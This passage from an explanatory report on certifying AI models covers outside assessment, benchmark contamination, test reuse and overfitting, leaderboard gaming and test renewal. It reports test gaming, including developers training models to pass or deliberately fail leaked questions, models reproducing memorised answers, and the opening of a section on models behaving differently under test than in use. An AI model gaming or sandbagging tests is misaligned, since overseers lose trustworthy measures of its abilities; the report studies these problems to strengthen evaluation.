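An examiner also only needs to spend more than a realistic attacker would, not match one with unlimited money. The examiner's advantage will shrink as tokens become cheaper. A score that has levelled off with one set of tools may also rise again with better ones. A reliable ceiling on performance would be most useful in cyberattack, but AISI had not found one in its simulated networks in May, where performance would probably have kept improving beyond 100 million tokens.

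### What outside assessment would need

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, supports outside assessment but warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) also warns that assessors could overlook the most consequential causes of risk or neglect the harms that affect people most. The group's example of failure is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

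Bogen, who co-wrote that analysis, gave more practical conditions in her 2025 talk. She said policymakers should define clear goals, choose a suitable mix of methods, set specific metrics and fund independent oversight. Her team had sorted hundreds of assessment methods by how broad they were and how independent the assessor was, and found that no single method was enough.

Bogen also thinks a bad result must have consequences. She said in September that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The same article reports CDT's concern that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights. The LessWrong post adds the condition that confidentiality agreements between a developer and its assessor should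 not keep the findings from regulators.

These conditions are in tension. CDT wants assessors to look beyond catastrophe, while Reuel warns that results become less accurate as the scope grows. Khan also found that clear goals and specific metrics are hard to provide for loss of control. Separate certificates for separate risks would ease the tension, since a weak test for one harm would not undermine a good test for another.

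### Certificates that a sceptic could accept

A sceptic could accept a dated statement about one risk that gives the test conditions and the examiners' level of confidence. For network attacks, it might state that on a certain day examiners ran a named version of the model, with its filters off, on 80 tasks, making 300 attempts at each with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. If the model failed every attempt at a task, they could put its success rate on that task below 1%, with 95% confidence, under those conditions. At AISI's average cost, the computing would cost about $240,000. The certificate would also record whether scores were still rising at the highest budget, and give an assurance level showing how much the examiners had taken on trust.

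Such a statement gives a regulator something to act on without requiring anyone to declare the model safe. The table gives some examples.

| What the certificate reports | What a regulator could reasonably decide |
|---|---|
| The model failed the dangerous tasks, and scores had stopped rising with budget | Allow release as far as this risk is concerned, until the certificate expires |
| The model failed most of them, but scores were still rising | Order a longer test, or limit access to vetted customers in the meantime |
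| The model succeeded with its safeguards off, but the safeguards held against the examiners | Allow release through the developer's own service, but not publication of the weights |
| No accepted test exists for this risk | Give no credit for a pass, and rely on monitoring, incident reports and limits on use |

The regulator would still have to decide how much risk to accept, which a test can't determine. A 1% success rate might be tolerable for defacing a website but not for designing a pathogen. NPR quotes Conrad Stosz of the research non-profit Transluce as saying that it also matters how a model is used and who has access to it. The same test result could therefore justify releasing a model to a hospital's security team but not to the general public.

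A developer whose model could not complete 80 hacking tasks on a certain day may prefer to advertise it simply as "certified safe". The law could bar developers from publishing any claim about a certificate except its exact wording, much as drug regulators restrict advertising to approved uses.

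## Can test questions be kept out of training data?

Even a carefully worded certificate is misleading if the model was trained on the test questions. This is called contamination, and it means the test may then measure memory instead of ability. A developer can also use leaked questions to train the model to pass or fail them, depending on whether it needs a high or low score.

### How questions reach a model

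Developers train models on text collected by crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically. A crawler that finds a public test will also find forum posts discussing the answers. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that people quickly copy new tests into other collections, so a developer that excludes the original file may still train on the questions.

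A test can also leak while an examiner is using it. Most frontier models run only on the developer's servers, so the examiner has to send the questions there, and the developer can log them. The log does not contain the official answers, but the developer's staff may be able to work them out. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) cites earlier research that warned that questions can leak this way as well as through crawled web pages.

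Test questions can also leak through other models. Developers often train a small model on text written by a larger one. If the larger model memorised a test, that text can pass on the answers, even if the smaller model's developer never handled the test.

Training on test questions can inflate a model's score even if the questions are reworded. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a fairly small model, with 13 billion weights, on reworded test questions, and its score rose to GPT-4's level. Filters that look for matching sequences of words can miss such rewording.

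A developer who hasn't seen the test can also train a model on thousands of new questions of the same type. Some of this is legitimate, since students get better at algebra by practising it. But the model may learn only the pattern of the questions. Angulo and colleagues describe models that scored highly on newly written word problems but often failed when researchers changed the names or numbers, or added an irrelevant clause.

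### Why secret questions close only one route

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types by the safeguard each one defeats. Their main conclusion is that keeping questions secret prevents only the direct type.

| Type | What gives the model the answer | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question itself, in any wording, in the training data | Keeping the questions secret, or filtering out every copy |
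| Derivative | The document from which the examiner wrote the question | Checking what the sources are, or asking questions that combine several of them |
| Temporal | News of an outcome that the model is supposed to predict | Asking about matters that were still unresolved when training ended |
| Distributional | Many similar questions in the training data | Changing the details of the questions, or generating new ones |
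| Acquired | Something the model finds during the test | Isolating the test and reading the record of what the model did |

Even if test questions stay secret, their answers can be in the training data. For example, an examiner might base questions about rare genetic diseases on published case reports. If the model trained on those reports, it can recall a diagnosis it was supposed to work out. Another question might ask the model to predict which gene causes a disease, given only the evidence available in 2020. A model trained on the 2023 paper that identified the gene can recall the answer instead.

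Whether earlier exposure to test material spoils a test depends on what is being certified. In a test of dangerous chemical knowledge, such as DualChem, recalling published chemistry is not a problem, because an attacker could use the same facts. It would be a problem in a test of whether the model can design a new compound. Angulo and colleagues therefore count earlier exposure as contamination only if it lets the model reach its score without the ability the test is meant to measure.

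### Defences and their weak points

The easiest defence is for the test's author to put a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file. Before training, developers search for the string and remove any document that contains it. This works only if every developer searches, and it fails when somebody copies a question without the string. The string can still help expose a leak, because a model that reproduces it was very probably trained on a marked file.

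Encrypting the test files with a password keeps web crawlers from reading the questions. But legitimate users need the password, and any of them could post the decrypted questions online. Encryption therefore guards against accidental training on the questions but does not stop a developer that wants them.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing tests in a form that models can answer but not learn from. As a language model reads a prompt, it turns the words into numbers and stores some of them to use in writing its answer. The test's author would publish these numbers instead of the words. A model can answer from the numbers, but training requires the original text. However, one model can't use another's numbers, so an examiner would have to translate them for each model, and a poor translation could lower the score. The scheme is still a research proposal, and it also depends on the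 text being impractical to reconstruct.

Examiners more often keep the questions on their own computers and never publish them. This works against crawlers, but Talwar warns that a hidden test can leak through a break-in or repeated use. A developer that submits many versions of a model and sees each score can learn which changes raise the score without seeing the questions. Examiners therefore need to replace questions they have used.

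Running the model on the examiner's own machines would keep the questions out of the developer's logs, but the developer would have to hand over the weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. A sealed environment that neither side can open alone would be a compromise. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose testing all models in identical sealed environments, with a signed record of every input and output.

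In principle, cryptography could protect both the questions and the weights. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. The examiner would encrypt a question, the developer's server would run the model on the encrypted text, and only the examiner could decrypt the answer. Talwar cites a design for such a system. But computing on encrypted data is far slower than ordinary computing, and some of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Encryption alone also does not prove that the developer ran the model it plans to release.

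Even perfect encryption would do nothing for the genetics test described earlier, because the case reports would still be public.

### Detecting contamination afterwards

A developer can search its training data for long sequences of words that match a test, but the search misses many paraphrases. Outsiders rarely have the data, but they can prompt the model and look for signs that it has memorized the test.

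OpenAI tested whether models had already seen SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems it published in August 2024. Each problem comes from a public software project. The model receives a fault report and has to change the code, and automatic tests check the result. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-5 had the official fix for each problem and 15 turns to draw out details that the other model had not been given. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

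All three models could reproduce parts of some problems or their official fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix, with the correct line numbers, from only a problem's identification number. This is strong evidence of contamination. However, OpenAI published examples but not the share of problems each model could reproduce, so the audit does not show how much contamination raised the scores.

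OpenAI also had at least six software engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the automatic tests required details, such as the name of a function, that the problem never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features that the problem didn't specify.

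These faults gave contaminated models an advantage, because a model that had memorized the official fix could supply the missing details, while one that solved only the stated problem could fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required but the problem did not, and correctly named the later software version that introduced it.

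OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too.

An examiner needs fresh questions to measure how far contamination has raised a score. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a private counterpart to the school mathematics test GSM8K, and compared models' scores on the two. According to Al-Lawati and colleagues, accuracy fell by up to 13% in some model families, including Mistral's. The typical drop was smaller, and Talwar notes that scores on the two tests were still correlated. A contaminated test may still rank models in roughly the right order, but a certificate depends on the score itself. If the pass mark is 80%, a model that scores 85% on the old questions and 75% on new ones should not pass.

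Talwar shows mathematically that an examiner who sees only a model's answers usually needs fresh questions. A model that has memorised a known test and knows nothing else can give exactly the same answers as one that has mastered the subject.

A known test can still be informative, however, if a manageable number of inputs make up nearly all real use. In one collection of Reddit posts, for example, the 10,000 most common words accounted for nearly 93% of all the words used, so an examiner could test speech software fairly well on a published list of those words. Similarly, if passengers constantly ask a transport company's chatbot the price of a monthly pass, a memorised answer is fine.

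A certifier could therefore publish many of its questions about ordinary use. This would not work for questions that test resistance to attack, because attackers look for an unusual request that gets past the model's safeguards.

### FrontierMath's funding and errors

FrontierMath consists of hundreds of original mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, that typically take specialists hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, a research organisation, created it with more than 60 mathematicians. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that no model could solve more than 2% of the problems when the test was announced in November 2024. OpenAI soon claimed a record score for its o3 model, and it emerged that the company had paid for the test.

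Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems for the benchmark and owned them. OpenAI could see all the problems and all the solutions except 50 solutions that Epoch was arranging to hold back. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians had not known that an AI company was paying for their work. There was only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

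Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but he said in The Decoder that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on held-out problems. OpenAI had run the test itself, possibly with more computing power and on a different selection of problems than Epoch used, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

Epoch has since compared how OpenAI's models do on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with how they do on problems whose solutions it doesn't have. The table combines results from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

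| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where Epoch holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, solved in at least one of two runs | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

If OpenAI had trained its models on the solutions, they should do better on the problems in the middle column than on the held-out ones. On Tier 4 they did worse, so there is no sign of cheating there, although the held-out problems may be easier. On Tiers 1–3 they did better, but with only 53 held-out problems, the margin of error on that gap is about 15 percentage points, so it could easily be chance.

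The errors turned out to be a bigger problem than the funding. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and a second review of a sample in 2024 found mistakes in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). The following month, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). Models ranked in much the same order afterwards, but their scores all rose (Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026)), so the test had understated their mathematical ability for a year and a half.

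### Secrecy against scrutiny

Most mathematicians could not have found these errors, because Epoch has published only 12 of the problems. In a test of dangerous abilities, similar errors would make a model look less dangerous than it is. If 42% of the official answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 58% and be judged safe under a limit of 60%.

Even when a test is public, people may not find its errors quickly. SWE-bench Verified was public from the start, and three experts had checked each problem, yet its faults went largely uncorrected for 18 months. But anyone who doubts OpenAI's audit can check the problems themselves, while most people have to take Epoch's word that the corrections to FrontierMath are right.

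Bias in the choice of questions is harder to notice than a wrong answer. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge, because its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. This puts those five at a disadvantage against any later model. In an extreme case, two equally good models might each solve half the tasks in a field. If an examiner used only tasks that model A solves and model B fails, A would score 100% and B would score zero.

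Wohnig and colleagues also object that a secret test lets its owner decide who can take it and how to mark it. A certifying body would have the same control, and its mistakes could keep a good product off the market or let a dangerous one through. Yet some secrecy is unavoidable, since a realistic question about making a pathogen could help an attacker.

### Secret now, public later

An examiner could keep the questions secret during the test and open them to scrutiny afterwards. Before the test, it would publish what the test measures, how the questions were written and selected, and how it will mark the answers. It would also publish a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of the questions and official answers.

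A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a different string, and in practice nobody can reconstruct the file from the string or make another file that matches it. Once the examiner retires and releases the questions, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches the original. The examiner should add random text to each question before hashing it, because otherwise a developer could hash a question it suspected was in the test and look for a match.

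This proves that the examiner did not swap the questions or alter the official answers after seeing a model's results, but a second body still has to check before the test that the questions are good. Wohnig and colleagues propose that examiners reveal a random selection to others, who would check it for errors and earlier leaks. These inspectors should have no stake in the results, whereas the developer that funded FrontierMath had privileged access to the test. Every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, but a few named inspectors are easier to investigate than everyone who has visited a website.

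Public release comes too late to correct the original decision, because an unsafe model may already be in use by the time somebody finds an error. The examiner should keep every model's answers so that it can mark them again. Epoch was able to do this in January 2026, after finding a fault in the program that graded one of the Tier 4 problems. The certificate should also say that the result may change. Questions about weapons could never become public, but Britain's AISI and America's CAISI could inspect each other's questions.

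Some tests do not need secret answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project includes problems that no mathematician has solved, with programs that check proposed solutions. Epoch charges for access to these programs but promises to offer it on equal terms. Few safety tests could work this way, because a program cannot easily check whether a model is honest or would refuse the right requests.

Examiners should also say what they do not know about contamination. Angulo and colleagues want every published score to state, for each of their five types, whether the examiner controlled for it, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. An examiner can investigate distributional and acquired contamination without the developer's help. For the other three types, it often needs facts about the training data, so a regulator can use an "unknown" there to decide what to ask the developer to attest. Angulo and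 colleagues reviewed 38 documents, including developers' reports on their own models. Only 5% fully explained how the evaluators had dealt with direct contamination, and none covered all five types. The two people who classified the documents often disagreed, so these figures are approximate.

### What would settle the dispute

An examiner could measure how well secrecy works. It could write twice as many questions as it needs, divide them at random, and use one half while keeping the other sealed, without sending it to any developer. After a year or two, it would give new models both halves. The random division makes the halves about equally difficult, so if models did better on the used half, the gap would show how much the questions had leaked.

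The test would have to be large. With scores near 50% and 200 questions in each half, the margin of error on the gap between one model's scores on the two halves is about 10 percentage points. With 2,000 questions in each half, it falls to about 3.

This experiment would miss contamination that affects both halves equally, for instance if the model had trained on their sources or on many similar questions. To detect that, the examiner would need freshly written questions from new sources, or altered versions of the old ones. It would also need to check that the new questions were no harder, which it could do by giving both sets to human experts, or to older models whose training ended before either set existed.

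Epoch could investigate whether OpenAI's access to FrontierMath helped its model by using the problems it already has. Anthropic and Google lack OpenAI's access to the solutions, so their models' results would show whether the held-out Tier 4 problems are easier. Suppose other developers' models scored 45 points higher on the held-out problems than on the ones OpenAI could see, while GPT-5.4 Pro scored only 30 points higher. If there were enough problems to rule out chance, the difference would suggest that access to the solutions had helped OpenAI's model, even though it scored lower on the problems OpenAI could see.

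## How often must a test be renewed?

Even if nobody leaks a question, a secret test becomes less reliable with use, because each score helps the developer decide which changes to keep, and some of those changes will have helped only with the questions in that test. This overfitting can happen without bad intent, for example when a developer simply releases its best-scoring version.

In an invented example, a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 400 questions. Each version can answer 70% of all possible questions of that type. Chance alone will give their scores a standard deviation of about 2.3 points (√(0.7 × 0.3 / 400)). If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will be about 74.3% on average, which is 4.3 points too high. On 400 fresh questions, the version with that score will average 70%.

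If the pass mark is 73%, a single version has about a 10% chance of passing, but there is a nearly 90% chance that at least one of the 20 passes. On a test of dangerous abilities, the developer would pick the version with the lowest score, which would look 4.3 points less capable than it is. Real versions of one model tend to get the same questions right, so the gain from choosing among them is usually smaller. But a developer that sees each score before it builds the next version can gain much more.

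### Why feedback does more damage than choice

Suppose a test has *n* questions and a developer submits *k* versions of a model. If the developer chooses all *k* versions before seeing any score, the largest error in the scores grows roughly as √((log *k*)/*n*). *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that the error can grow as √(*k*/*n*) if the developer uses earlier scores to design later versions. Going from 20 versions to 2,000 makes the first error about 1.6 times as large and the second 10 times as large. To cancel the increase, the examiner would need about 2.5 times as many questions in the first case and 100 times as many in the second.

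Blum and Hardt prove the faster growth with an attack on a yes-or-no test. The attacker knows nothing about the subject:

1. It submits many sheets of random answers and notes the scores.
2. It throws away every sheet that scored below 50%.
3. For each question, it gives the answer that most of the remaining sheets gave.

Each remaining sheet is slightly better than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. The table gives rough calculations for a test of 400 questions.

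| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority vote | Score on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 61% | 50% |
| 400 | 57% | 71% | 50% |

A developer seeking certification is unlikely to do exactly this, but ordinary development can resemble it. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who looks for useful variables among 10,000. The analyst keeps those that seem to predict the answer in both the training data and the hidden test data, then combines 500 of them. The combination scored over 63% on the hidden test, even though the answers were random and no method could really do better than 50%.

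### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, the reusable holdout, puts an algorithm between the developer and the hidden questions. The developer also gets a practice set of similar questions, which it can use freely. The algorithm handles each submission as follows:

1. It scores the model on both the practice set and the hidden set.
2. If the two scores are close, it reports only the practice score. The developer learns that its practice result holds up, and almost nothing about the hidden questions.
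3. If the scores differ by more than a threshold, it reports the hidden score with a small random error added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering and the examiner has to write new questions.

The algorithm also varies the threshold at random, so the developer can't find it by trial and error. In the simulation, this prevented the false result.

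The number of safe uses grows roughly as the square of the number of hidden questions, so doubling the questions allows about four times as many uses (Hardt 2015, *The reusable holdout*). *The Generic Holdout* (2018) explains that this limit applies to "bad" hypotheses, which here are submissions whose practice results do not hold up. A developer whose practice results hold up uses very little of the limit.

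Most examiners, however, cannot get the formal guarantee. For an examiner to be 95% confident that its answers to 20 submissions are all within 5 points of the truth, Dwork and colleagues' theorem would require about 4.5 million hidden questions, even with a budget of one unit. They say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and their simulation worked with 10,000 data points.

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's remedy, is simpler and needs no practice set:

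1. The examiner stores the best score it has reported to the developer so far.
2. It scores each new version privately.
3. If the new version beats the stored score by more than a set margin, the examiner reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old one.

With a margin of 5 points, the reported score can rise only about 20 times, however often the developer submits, so the possible error grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions from a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a platform for prediction competitions, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. That contest had little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder barely distorts a ranking that is already reliable. The evidence that it resists gaming comes from their simulated attack.

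The Ladder is weaker against a developer that submits under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

### What a certifier should tell the developer

A certifier can limit what developers learn without using either algorithm, most simply by reporting only a pass or a fail. Dwork and colleagues prove that if the earlier results could have come out in *m* different ways, the chance that the test badly misjudges the next version is at most *m* times what it would be for a version fixed in advance. *m* is 4 after two pass-or-fail results, but about 160,000 after two exact scores on 400 questions, which makes the guarantee worthless.

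The certifier should also cap the number of attempts, perhaps at three per model, and count submissions from subsidiaries and partners towards the cap. If several certifying bodies share a test, they need to count attempts jointly. Before issuing a certificate, a certifier could give the passing version a second set of questions that no developer has had feedback on. In the invented example, the lucky version would again have only about a 10% chance of passing.

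A developer whose model fails needs more than a coarse result to know what to fix. The certifier could explain the failure with examples from a separate set of questions that do not count towards the result. Customers also want details, but publishing them means the test must be renewed sooner. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) examines tests that report several criteria, which readers may weight as they like. If the number of criteria is fixed, the number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But if the number of criteria also grows, even logarithmically, the number of questions may need to grow as the square root of the number of submissions. The paper's simulated attacks used at least 2,048 submissions, so a certifier that allows three could publish a fairly detailed report at little risk.

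### How much reuse has hurt in practice

Benchmarks have generally survived reuse better than the worst-case theory suggests. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes two studies from 2019. In one, researchers collected new photographs for ImageNet, an image-recognition test that thousands of papers had reused, and the models ranked in nearly the same order as before. In the other, the public rankings in Kaggle contests were a good guide to the final ones. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) adds that accuracy fell on new test sets like ImageNet's, but improvements on the old sets mostly carried over, which suggests that overfitting was not the main cause of the drop.

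Blum and Hardt's explanation is that people who use a test only to check whether their latest version clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. This gives a certifier little reassurance, because a certifier's test may be much smaller than those used in machine learning, which *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes typically have at least 10,000 examples. DualChem, for instance, has 600 questions. Developers can also now automate their attempts. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) examines searches in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the versions that score best on a fixed test are kept. The programs can come to fit the test without anyone intending it. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that people commonly choose a model's training settings by their effect on the test score.

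### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused Chatbot Arena, then the best-known public ranking of language models, of letting large developers pick their best result. Visitors to the site ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Developers could enter several unreleased versions under false names and publish only the score of the version they chose.

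Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google on the main board between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Meta's total was 43 when they included a separate board for image tasks. They found none from academic laboratories.

They also entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In both cases a developer could have published the higher score and withdrawn the other. Their simulations of the average gain are less useful because the paper reports them inconsistently, giving about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

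LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and that by its own analysis the gain is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual rating scale, a model with an 11-point lead is expected to win about 51.6% of votes against its rival, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%. LMArena also said that the gain shrinks towards zero as new visitors vote, that any developer may test private versions, and that it had published its policy in March 2024.

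The two identical copies did have overlapping margins of error, as LMArena says, but a developer who picks the best of several scores still benefits from the lucky error. LMArena's reply about fresh votes is stronger, and it identifies an advantage over tests with a fixed set of questions. LMArena also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes after release. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules that would require every score to be published, ban withdrawals, and cap private versions at, for example, three at a time. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, but others can easily repeat their main experiment.

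Developers also collect visitors' questions from every private version they test. Singh and colleagues trained a model on data that was 70% from the site, and it won 49.9% of comparisons on a related test called ArenaHard, up from 23.5% without the site's data. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result does not show that scores on the site would rise as much. Even so, each extra attempt a certifier allows can reveal its questions to the developer as well as scores.

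### How quickly models outgrow a test

A test also becomes useless when models become too good at it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found nearly half saturated, meaning they no longer distinguished well between models. Older tests were saturated more often. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that models master the easy questions first, so as a test ages, a growing share of its questions provides no useful information.

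The ARC-AGI tests show how fast this can happen. They consist of puzzles that people can manage but models have found hard. The first edition, from 2019, stayed difficult for years, but Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on it in July 2026. In the third edition, released in March 2026, models have to work out the rules of small interactive environments. People can solve all of them, while the best frontier model at the time scored 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 30% on 24 July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software and tools it uses to compare models on equal terms.

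The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a second result from the same day, 99.9%, with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% therefore comes from the set-up, not from progress over time. An examiner that replaces a test once scores pass 90% would have retired this one immediately under the second harness and kept it under the first.

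These scores don't show that developers overfitted to ARC-AGI-3, since the models may really have improved that much. A saturated test can also remain useful as a minimum standard. Most new cars pass their brake tests, for example, but the tests still catch the ones that don't. Saturation is a bigger problem for tests of dangerous abilities, because once every new model solves all the tasks, the examiner can't tell which models could do something more dangerous.

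### A quarterly schedule and machine-written questions

The history of ARC-AGI-3 supports Hassabis's proposal to renew tests about every quarter, because a body that replaced its tests once a year would have had to keep using ARC-AGI-3 until March 2027. But a quarter is a poor measure of how much repeated attempts have worn out a test. In a quarter, an examiner would report five results if five developers submitted one version each, but 100 if they submitted 20 each. It would be better to retire questions after a fixed number of attempts or after three months, whichever comes first.

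Four new editions a year would need a large supply of questions. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) had AI models write questions from textbooks. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out a chain of reasoning steps, then wrote a multiple-choice question that required them. Claude Opus 4.6 checked the steps and the answer. The researchers produced 1,854 questions on machine learning and finance for $515, or about 28 cents each.

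Experts found wrong official answers in 3 of 100 randomly chosen machine-learning questions and in none of 102 finance questions. Other researchers found higher error rates, 5% and 6.5%, in two widely used tests written by people. But checking each question took about 24 minutes, which costs about $40 at an assumed $100 an hour, more than 100 times as much as writing the question.

Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the questions can only be as good as the models that write them, and that experts still have to check the questions. If a certifier uses a developer's model to write the test, the questions pass through that developer's servers, and the model may do better on questions in its own style than on those in a rival's. The method also does not yet cover the tasks that matter most in safety tests, such as breaking into a simulated network. Machine-written questions look most useful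 for tests of factual knowledge, where an examiner needs many questions and can check the answers quickly.

### Making each edition equally hard

New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones. If a model scores 70% in spring and its successor scores 66% in autumn, the successor may be worse or the autumn test may be harder. If the pass mark is 68%, the certifier has to know which is the case. Al-Lawati and colleagues count this loss of a steady baseline among the main drawbacks of constantly updated tests. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) gives the example of a Hugging Face ranking whose first and second versions could not be compared directly because they used different tests.

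School examiners solve this problem with anchor questions, which appear in both editions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes a standard statistical model for putting all the questions on one scale. The chance that a model of ability *θ* answers a question correctly is

*c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>),

where *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and *c* is the chance of a correct guess. Suppose a question has four options, so *c* is 0.25, and *a* is 1. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of getting it right. If the question were one unit harder, the chance would be about 45%. The examiner estimates these numbers from many models' answers and holds them constant for the anchors, so that results from both editions fall on the same scale.

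Anchors are less reliable for AI models because developers have had the longest time to learn these questions, through feedback or leaks into training data. A new model may therefore do better on the anchors than on the fresh questions. The examiner could conclude that the new edition is harder and lower the pass mark, when the model had only overfitted to the anchors.

Examiners of AI can avoid this problem by giving both editions in full to a set of old models, as they might when checking for contamination. If ten old models average 62% on the spring edition and 57% on the autumn edition, the autumn edition is about 5 points harder for models of that strength, and the pass mark should fall from 68% to about 63%. This works only if none of the old models has seen or been tuned to either edition. The certifier also needs the right to keep using old models after their developers stop selling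 them. Very capable new models may find different questions hard, so the old models should include some nearly as strong as the new ones.

### Who pays, and what would fix the interval

Checking a quarterly edition of 2,000 questions would take about 800 hours at Islam and colleagues' rate, or 3,200 hours a year. That is roughly two full-time experts for each subject, which an industry whose largest companies spend billions can afford. Long practical tasks would cost far more to build and check, and they may be the ones a certifier most needs to replace.

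If developers fund the certifier, a flat yearly fee would let each one submit many versions at no extra cost, although every submission wears out the test for everyone. A charge per attempt would make developers pay for that wear, but it might also discourage them from submitting versions with better safeguards. The flat fee should therefore probably cover the first attempt and any retest the certifier requests. If the certifier had to pay for renewal out of a fixed budget, it would be tempted to keep using a worn-out test, and the public would bear the risk from the unsafe models that passed.

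Nobody can calculate the right interval from theory alone, because the formulas give worst cases. A certifier could measure it by adapting the leak-detection experiment, which compares two random halves of a test. This time it would give every model both halves from the start but report only the results on the first, as Kaggle holds back contestants' scores on part of a test until the end. Both halves would be equally exposed to leaks, so if the submitted versions gradually did better on the first half than on the second, the difference would come from feedback. With 2,000 questions in each half, the margin of error for one model would again be about 3 points, but combining results from several developers would narrow it.

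The certifier would then record how the gap grew with each attempt and each month. If it stayed below 1 point after 100 attempts, the certifier could keep the questions longer and spend the savings on harder tasks. If it reached 3 points after 20 attempts, even a quarterly schedule would be too slow for a developer that submits a new version every week. This comparison would not detect saturation, so the certifier would also need to track how many questions the best models still get wrong.

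## Does a model behave in use as it did under test?

A certifier can use fresh, secret questions to learn how a model behaves during the test, but the model may behave differently with customers. American regulators had this problem with Volkswagen's diesel cars, which met the pollution limit in the laboratory and far exceeded it on the road.

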